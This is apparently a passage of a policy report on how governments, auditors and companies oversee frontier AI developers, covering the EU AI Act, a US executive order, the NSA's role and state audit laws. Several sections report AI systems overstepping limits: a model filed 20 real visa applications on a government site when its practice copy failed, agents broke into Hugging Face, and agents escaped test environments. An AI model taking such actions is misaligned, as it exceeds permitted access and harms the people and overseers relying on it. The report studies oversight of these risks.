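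The accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. On legislation, the signatories said only that turning its steps into law may make sense as the technology evolves.

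Officials and the companies set deadlines for the Accord when they met on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January as well. A company could therefore meet every deadline by letting management hire the auditor before the committee has met and before there are any minimum standards to audit against.

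### What computing suppliers can see

Many developers rent at least some of their computers from cloud suppliers, who can observe part of the work from outside the company. A supplier knows who is paying, how many chips of which type the customer has rented and for how long. It can usually also measure how much electricity the chips draw and how much data moves between machines. These patterns may suggest what the customer is doing. A large training run typically keeps thousands of closely linked chips busy for weeks, whereas the computing needed to answer users' questions rises and falls with demand.

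The supplier can also estimate how much computation took place:

C = N × P × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of each chip, u is the fraction of that speed the customer achieves, and t is the time. For example, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The 2023 US executive order on AI used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for frontier models. A supplier that doesn't know u can set it to 1 to calculate the most computation the customer could have done. If the result is below the threshold, the supplier can rule out a larger run on those machines without looking at any of the customer's data.

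In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed applying "know-your-customer" rules to computing suppliers, an idea Schuett includes in his survey of the field. Banks already have to verify who their clients are. Under a similar rule, a supplier would verify the identity of anyone renting more than a set amount of computing power, and could keep records for the government. Auditors could also use such records to check a company's claim that it has made no undisclosed large training run, by comparing its list of runs with its suppliers' bills.

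Computing suppliers could learn little about the models from their billing records. Contracts and encryption usually keep suppliers away from customers' data, code and weights, so a supplier can't normally tell whether a training run is teaching a model biology or translation. It also can't see whether safeguards work or whether managers overruled their safety staff. A developer can split its work among several suppliers, none of which sees the total. Usage patterns have also become harder to interpret, because reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of answers during training, which can look much like serving customers.

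Computing suppliers have their own interests in the developers they serve. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent computers to it, and Google also competes with it. A supplier may hesitate to report a customer whose growth makes it money, and a developer has good reason not to let a rival monitor it more closely.

The proposal works least well when a developer owns its data centres, as Google, Meta and xAI do. The record of computing use is then an internal company document, and managers control access to it. A chip maker still knows what it sold and a power company knows how much electricity the site uses, but neither can tell what the machines are computing. Google also designs its own AI chips, so an outside chip seller would know about only part of its computing capacity. To learn more, an outsider would need the inspections and tamper-evident logs that Brundage and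 colleagues reserve for their highest level of assurance. The Accord's four layers give suppliers no role in monitoring their customers, although Nvidia sells chips to much of the industry and Google rents out computing power.

### The argument over internal placement

Supporters of internal oversight say it is faster. An employee can look into an alert within minutes, while an outsider may first have to negotiate access. Speed is a good argument for internal monitoring but a weaker one for internal audit. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, and a rapid internal review takes six to eight weeks, up to about half that time. An annual audit, the usual frequency for high-risk areas in other industries, would come too late for several releases. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding automated, continuous auditing, which is expensive to set up and needs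 supervision itself.

Insiders also know the context. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that internal teams know their systems deeply, and that outside assessments can complement internal processes but not replace them. The Forum's members benefit if outsiders keep to a supporting role, but the point about knowledge is fair. An outsider who visits for three weeks may not know that staff ignore a particular dashboard. But insiders may share the assumptions they're supposed to question, especially if they helped build the controls. A company can reduce this problem by making staff wait before they audit their former team's work.

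The secrecy argument for internal audit is harder to answer, because internal auditors work on the company's secure systems and sensitive material needn't leave the building. In co-sourcing, a permanent head of internal audit brings in outside specialists but can withhold the most sensitive records from them. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as an example of how this could work. METR relied mainly on the company's answers about detailed assumptions and didn't inspect most of the sensitive evidence behind them. This protects secrets, but anyone who relies on the review must also trust the insiders who gave the answers.

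The main argument against internal placement is that the company controls its auditors' pay and promotions. They may also own shares that gain value when a launch goes well, and a serious finding could delay that launch by weeks or months. Defenders reply that the board can appoint the head of internal audit and set that person's pay, and that outside auditors may depend on the company's fees. Schuett adds that an independent audit team gives whistleblowers someone to approach without taking dangerous information outside the company. But he accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, so he also wants external auditors and, eventually, regulation.

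Managers can also limit what the auditors examine. In a well-run company the head of internal audit proposes a plan and the board approves it, so managers can't formally remove a topic. They can still influence the plan through what they disclose, since directors won't ask for an audit of a project they've never heard of. Unrestricted access to records lets auditors find projects that nobody has mentioned.

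Gomez and colleagues favour co-sourcing as the best balance, which seems right for most companies. Internal auditors are well placed to hold broad, permanent access and to keep directors informed. But the auditors' conclusions alone are weak evidence for the public, because nobody outside the company can check them.

### Signs of a nominal internal function

Some internal audit teams do little actual auditing. Directors and outside evaluators can look for all of the signs below, though no single sign proves that a team has this problem.

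- The chief executive appoints the head of internal audit, sets that person's pay or can dismiss them without the board's agreement.
- Managers approve audit reports before directors see them, and the head of internal audit never meets the committee without executives in the room.
- The plan covers policies and organisation charts year after year but never a contested release or a model that the company uses only internally.
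- Auditors have to request each record separately, and the records arrive after the decision they concern.
- Nobody on the team can rerun a model test or read the monitoring code, and there is no budget for outsiders who can.
- The same findings return in successive reports, with new deadlines and no consequences for the executive responsible.
- Employees don't know that they can take a concern to internal audit.

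Directors can also test the reporting line themselves. With one or two trusted engineers, they could stage a harmless incident that the monitoring software should catch, without warning the people who handle the alerts. They would then record who noticed it, what each person wrote about it, and how many days passed before the board committee heard about it.

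## Access held by government: technical institute, regulator or security agency

Internal auditors can see nearly everything inside a developer, but the public has no way to check their conclusions. A government could check those conclusions, since its officials can hold security clearances and a legislature can give them powers that no private evaluator has. The choice of which government body holds the access affects which risks get attention, who learns the results and what happens when the results are bad.

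Britain and the United States both began with technical institutes, which employ researchers to test models but can't order a company to do anything. The European Union chose a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. In June 2026 the United States gave a leading role to a security agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps defend sensitive government networks.

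### Four bodies compared

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | EU AI Office | US NSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Large research team; tests for misuse, autonomy and weak safeguards | Small team; more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Technical staff and outside experts; knows the law best | Hacking and foreign threats; may know little about how AI companies work |
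| Secrecy | Can use classified information about threats | Can test in classified settings | Handles trade secrets under EU law | Works in secret by default |
| Independence from ministers | Part of a government department | Part of the Commerce Department | Answers to the commissioners, not to a national minister | Part of the Department of War (the Pentagon) |
| Power to act | Advice only | Advice only | Can demand information and impose fines | Decides which models the 2026 order covers, but can't use the order to block a release |
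| Openness to the public | Publishes methods and some results | Has stopped publishing its research | Publishes guidance; companies can challenge its decisions in court | Keeps its tests and thresholds classified |

The UK's AI Security Institute does not claim to certify models. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute was renamed in February 2025, describes the science as too young for outside tests to establish that a system is safe. It proposes testing in stages. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including quality checks. If the results are worrying, researchers spend a week or two trying to draw more out of the model by hand, and a large jump in capability can justify several weeks of work by experts in the relevant field. State evaluators can also build tests around threats that only governments know about. But ministers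 can change the institute's priorities. When they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", they also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

CAISI has been much more exposed to politics. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Developers often gave it models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and specialists from other agencies could join the tests. But no statute guarantees that CAISI will continue to exist. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI's director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. He had given up Anthropic shares to take the post.

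His successor resigned within months. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a centre with no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most people still know it as CAISI.

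The AI Office is the only one of the four that can fine a developer for refusing to provide information. It belongs to the Commission, which also wants Europe to have a competitive AI industry, so it isn't independent of politicians in the way a central bank is. But no single national minister can dismiss its head over an awkward finding, and it has to justify its decisions in writing because they can be challenged in court.

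Enforcement powers can make companies more guarded. A developer that may later face a fine has good reason to have its lawyers check every answer, while its engineers may talk more freely to researchers who can only advise. This is a reasonable argument for keeping an institute without enforcement powers even where a regulator exists. But such an institute depends on the developer's goodwill and can do little with a serious finding except pass it to a body with more authority.

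### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had proved unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A law firm's summary on Mondaq, a site that collects legal commentary, describes the order's procedure for reviewing frontier models.

1. The departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The Department of War acts through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.
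2. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. Commerce takes part through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI.
3. The same departments develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability and set the threshold above which the government takes a special interest in it.
4. A developer may submit a model. The director of the NSA decides whether it exceeds the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
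5. The developer then gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it early so that they can strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose these partners together, but the order gives no criteria for choosing them.
6. Nothing in this part of the order authorises the government to require a licence, permit or other approval before a developer builds or releases a model.

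The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait longer. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days. Thirty days still includes about 21 working days, close to the 20 in the EU's Code of Practice, but it is a maximum, so testers aren't guaranteed that long.

National Law Review notes that NIST, which has traditionally handled federal work on AI standards, has only a consulting role. CAISI, which is part of NIST and had completed more than 40 evaluations, therefore has a formal say in the designation only through NIST's advice. The order gives that decision to an official whose agency knows far more about hacking than about the other dangers a model might pose.

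The bar on licensing is also weaker than it looks, because it only prevents officials from using the order as authority to block a release, and they may have other powers. While the departments were still designing the framework, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". After seeing this, a company may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

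### The framework and its first user

The departments finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, notes that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. The White House has nonetheless withheld the framework, and CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

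Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed-source models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define which capabilities or risks qualify. During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with restrictions on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Several officials take part in the review, rather than a single agency. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to public release as possible.

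This last request makes sense if the government wants to test what customers will get, but it is a poor way to learn about models that a company uses only internally, including early versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement, but only OpenAI appears to have publicly confirmed submitting a model. Altman said the government had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* quotes him as saying of the voluntary process, "But we of course did it," and reports that he called it productive. Without seeing the framework or the findings,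 outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would have delayed the launch.

### The case for a security agency

The NSA has intelligence about foreign hackers that a civilian researcher may never see. Suppose a model finds a new way into the control system of a power station. A civilian tester can establish that the method works, but an NSA analyst may also know that a foreign government has spent years looking for one, which makes the finding much more urgent. The agency has cleared staff and secure computers, so it can check the finding against that intelligence without disclosing it to anyone new.

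Secrecy can also make the tests better, because a developer that knows the exact test can train its model to do well or badly on it. A foreign government could also use a detailed report to decide which capabilities to steal. Semafor's *View* adds that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of coming capabilities. The government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway, because it could help both defend and attack computer systems.

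These arguments support involving the NSA more strongly than they support putting it in charge. CAISI's agreements already allow testing in classified settings, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, lets it draw on their knowledge of threats. The NSA could supply classified information and secure facilities while a civilian institute designed the tests and judged the results. CAISI would need far more money and steadier leadership to do this well.

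### Objections to the NSA's role

**Classified findings.** If a report on a model is classified, a hospital can't read it when deciding whether to use the model, and independent researchers can't check it for mistakes. Under the order, the NSA's director helps set the threshold and then decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside this process has both the expertise and the access to catch errors.

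A dispute over encryption in December 2026 showed how hard it is for the public to judge official assessments of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed new findings. According to Reuters, the White House repeated the government's view that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements could be true, since replacing encryption takes years and has to start before the danger arrives. But a bank deciding how much to spend on upgrades this year would want to see the reasoning behind them.

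De Mooy suggests a compromise based on export controls. For decades the American government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds at which its export rules applied, but kept its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret. Smaller developers would then know whether the rules apply to them, although hacking skill is harder to express as a single number than key length.

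**The order's classified tests measure hacking ability.** A model could fall below the threshold and still help someone make a biological weapon or deceive its testers. The framework's definition mentions national security risks more broadly, but without the text, people outside government can't tell whether officials test for them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

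The NSA breaks into foreign computers, and its director has traditionally also led US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations online. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software is therefore both a danger for the agency to assess and a tool it might want. Its defensive role should make it want the flaws fixed quickly, but it may prefer to use them for spying first. In an earlier case, the NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and warned the company only after someone had stolen the tool it used. In 2017 other attackers used the stolen tool to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted British hospitals.

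No public evidence suggests that the NSA has misjudged an AI model for this reason, and its interest in hacking also explains much of its expertise. But the conflict is a strong reason to have someone else check its decisions. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and work with the agencies concerned. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the developers' money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The weakness of the proposal is that the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would designate the assessors. The centres would therefore be less clearly independent of the government customer than of the developers.

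### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump established the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the administration's AI policy and recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the Force has 120 days to submit its recommendations, which would make the deadline 1 February 2027. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) instead counts from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which would move the deadline to 12 February.

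The Force coordinates other bodies and doesn't test models itself. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the White House Accord. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing a system through which developers would report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The Force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", a broader set of risks than the NSA tests for. According to a White House account, the first meeting didn't cover new laws or rules.

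The Force's first case involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

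The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and its leaders said they would not tolerate delay, but they cited no penalty. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Clayton has said the Force is considering mandatory reporting. Until reporting is mandatory, the government will learn of many incidents only if the company notices them and chooses to report them, as Anthropic did.

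The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes it as the department's main point of contact with the Force and the coordinator of its civil and criminal AI cases. The task force could give the Force's demands some legal backing, although its stated aims concentrate on those who misuse AI, including foreign governments and criminals.

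The Force also agreed the Accord's deadlines with the signatories on 3 December. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, had already asked what government testing is for if companies are to arrange their own evaluations. One answer is that the government should test for threats that require classified knowledge and check a sample of the private auditors' work. The Force hasn't yet said whether it agrees, and CAISI would struggle to do both on $10 million a year.

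### Leicht's case for overseeing companies

Under the American framework, models are reviewed when they are nearly ready for release. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that the government needs permanent oversight of the companies. He says many of the worst risks come from decisions such as how to set up a training run, and that the time to intervene may come long before a model reaches customers. About a week after Astra surprised its first users, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally. The government would have learned little about that model from a check tied to Astra's release.

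Leicht wants a few people inside each company at all times to read logs, follow the internal chat, talk to executives and keep a direct line to the government. After an incident, they would investigate and report on what needs to change. They would come from outside evaluators such as METR rather than from the government, which would secure their access and ask them for information when needed.

Leicht gives several reasons for using outside organisations. He thinks the government lacks the staff, and that it isn't clear which department will end up in charge of AI. If the Commerce Department builds a team and the Treasury is then put in charge, the team's expertise may go to waste, whereas an outside organisation could work for whichever department is chosen. Evaluators also already know the developers' staff. Leicht suspects that if NSA experts joined a company's chat channel, the employees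 would stop using it. He also thinks that placing officials in the daily work of private companies, as the Chinese Communist Party does, would be too intrusive.

Leicht would prefer a law, but he expects Congress to move too slowly. As a stopgap, he proposes that a White House official who sees something worrying call the company and tell it to let the evaluators look. He thinks the companies would comply to avoid a fight with the administration. He admits that this is constitutionally doubtful and leaves a great deal to the executive's discretion. He also accepts that evaluators may grow too close to their hosts, so the government would still need some experts of its own to oversee the evaluators.

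The most serious problem with his plan is the discretion it gives the White House. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen restrictions on the use of its models in autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the move "Orwellian". An administration in a dispute like this would benefit greatly from having permanent observers in the company's chat channels. Anthropic would have a strong reason to move sensitive conversations elsewhere, and the evaluators could lose the trust that makes them useful. Using outsiders doesn't solve this if the White House can ask them for whatever it likes.

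Reviewing models one at a time limits that danger, because the reviewer has a defined question and a deadline. But it leaves out most of what worries Leicht. He has the better argument about what to oversee, particularly since companies now use powerful models internally before anyone else sees them. His plan needs a written mandate listing what the evaluators may examine, which requests they must refuse and who besides the White House receives their reports.

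Congress now has drafts that could provide one. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent verification organisations, which is closer to Leicht's preference. The SAFE draft would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

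## Giving access a legal basis

A developer that gives evaluators access by agreement can refuse them the next time. Suppose METR finds that a company's monitoring misses half of the attacks METR staged. The company may fix the software, but it doesn't have to invite METR back before the next release. If a law requires the audit, the company has to admit an auditor next year, whatever the last report found.

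A law can also stop the company from controlling the scope of the work. Goyal and colleagues point out that the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face lasted six days and covered seven questions agreed with OpenAI beforehand. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved. A regulator with compulsory power could have chosen its own questions and demanded access to the model.

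Finally, a law can penalize companies that refuse access. A contract does this to some extent, since an evaluator can sue a company that breaks it. But the company negotiated the contract and could leave out anything it didn't want examined.

Consent still has advantages. METR got its deep access at Anthropic without waiting for legislation, and none of the American state laws below compels comparable access.

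### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are headquartered, and adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 91* page sets out the power to demand documents, and its *Article 92* page sets out the power to test models. A case that ended in a fine would normally proceed as follows.

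1. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. It can skip this step.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission requests documents or other information it needs to judge whether the company complies. The request has to state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply, but the company remains responsible for what they write.
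3. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It may also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.
4. The Commission issues a decision listing what the company must open, by what technical means and by when.
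5. If the Commission suspects a breach, it sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, before the Commission decides on a fine.

Article 92 mentions access through interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. It lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can demand every level of access that the company's employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. The regulation also provides for live or near-live data feeds, so the power could support monitoring for a set period as well as a single test. The access must still be appropriate to the purpose of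 the evaluation, which gives companies grounds to challenge an excessive demand.

The Commission can even make a company switch off logs that would record what the testers do, presumably to keep the test questions secret.

The Commission picks any outside experts, and the company may object but has no veto. The Commission can choose them through an open call or from a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When judging independence, it must consider an expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, but it could still appoint someone who has them. Excluding everyone with such contracts would rule out many of the most experienced people. Apollo Research, for example, describes itself as working with all the frontier developers on pre-release tests.

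Fines come under Article 101. For failings such as poor safeguards, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

F = max(€15 million, 0.03 × T)

Here T is the company's turnover. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is prima facie evidence that the company broke the law and serious harm is likely. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each formal request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

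### Outside testing under the Code of Practice

The Commission conducts its own evaluations when it has particular doubts. Routine outside testing comes under the Code of Practice, where the company chooses the evaluator and the rules on access are looser. Apollo Research notes that the Code counts access to the chain of thought and, where appropriate, to activations and gradients as adequate for a company's in-house evaluators. For outside evaluators, the Code requires only "appropriate" access, and Apollo wants official guidelines on what that means. The AI Office is also working on independence and qualification requirements for outside evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants in workshop on qualification requirements for external evaluators*.

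ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has called outside testing of very capable models an obligation under the AI Act. That seems to overstate the law a little, because the detailed commitment is in the Code, which companies sign voluntarily. A company that doesn't sign can try to show compliance in another way. An evaluator working under the Code reports first to the company, though the AI Office can demand the results under Article 91.

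### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, probably on the 24th. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which was a Saturday. The Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent a second set of questions, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies.

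On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments, including how many there had been and which had affected Europe. It also asked what the companies had changed in response, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, the AI Office will eventually have to look at logs and models itself, because better questions won't be enough.

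In November, Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step, although Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called the earlier requests an investigation. Public reports up to the end of that month mention only questions. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups urge the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties currently depend on what the companies declare about themselves.

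The powers may also not fully cover models before release. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Courts may have to decide whether this reading is right. Even if it is, it could be hard to examine a model used only inside an American company until something has gone wrong.

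### Illinois

Illinois has taken a different approach by legally requiring AI companies to hire an auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 7 July 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose revenues, including those of their affiliates, were above $500 million in the previous year.

From 1 January 2028, each of these companies has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must cover risks from models the company uses internally. Once a year, a third party must audit whether the company has met its duties under that section of the law. The company and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result.

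The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. But the company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The access clause doesn't mention testing models. An auditor could argue that checking a framework sometimes requires a test, but the company might reply that a model isn't "material". If the company refuses access, the Act gives the auditor no direct remedy. Only the attorney general can sue, perhaps on the grounds that the company hasn't had the audit the law requires. The auditor must describe the information it reviewed, so readers may be able to tell if something important was missing.

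Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general may therefore have to rely on a report the company has edited when deciding whether to sue it. But the company must keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so a court could still order it to produce the original.

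A bad report carries no automatic penalty. If it shows that the company broke its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act does not let the attorney general stop a release. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes, so the published report will probably matter more than the fine.

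### California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as using the same template as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (as amended in 2026), with an added audit requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the difference as one between disclosure and verification. California and New York require developers to assess their risks and publish how they address them, but don't require them to let an outsider check this. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also found no equivalent audit duty in either state's law, though it dates from July 2026, before California finished that year's legislative session.

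Two California bills deal with auditing more directly. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage, so the bill encouraged certification without requiring it. The original AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither original version gave auditors a general right of access to frontier developers. Legislators amended both bills, so anyone relying on them should check the final texts.

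### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a bill that would provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers' duties would vary with their size and include independent audits.

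Private "independent verification organizations" would audit developers under government licences. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, explains that the verifiers would compete and develop their own methods, but would all judge whether a developer had adequately mitigated catastrophic risk. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. Judging whether mitigation is adequate is more ambitious, and harder to do consistently, than what Illinois auditors will mostly do, which is check whether a company has kept its own promises.

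Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify its order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Each violation would cost up to $10 million per day, and deliberate violations would be crimes. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, which might prevent a repeat of the improvised export-control order that shut down Anthropic's models earlier in 2026. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

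The table compares the arrangements as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Who is covered | Who picks the auditor | What the auditor may see | Who receives the report | What follows a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | The Commission | Whatever the evaluation needs, including weights and employee-level access | The Commission | Corrective measures, removal from the market, fines |
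| EU, Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The company | "Appropriate" access | The company; the AI Office can demand it | The company responds; the AI Office may start its own evaluation |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The company | All materials reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules | The company; the state and the public get a redacted copy | Possible lawsuit, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
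| California SB 813 and AB 1405, as introduced | Developers seeking a certificate (SB 813); AI auditors (AB 1405) | The company | No general right of access | Depends on the final texts | No certificate, so no defence in court (SB 813) |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers | No audit duty | No audit duty | No audit duty | No audit duty |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developers, with duties depending on size | Probably the company, from licensed verifiers | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Emergency order if catastrophe is imminent, up to $10 million per violation per day |

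Of these, only Article 92 clearly lets a public body choose both the auditor and the questions.

### Trade secrets

Companies' most common objection is that auditors could leak what they see. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary access to a model's interface can let people copy some of its abilities or extract training data. Charnock and colleagues add that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

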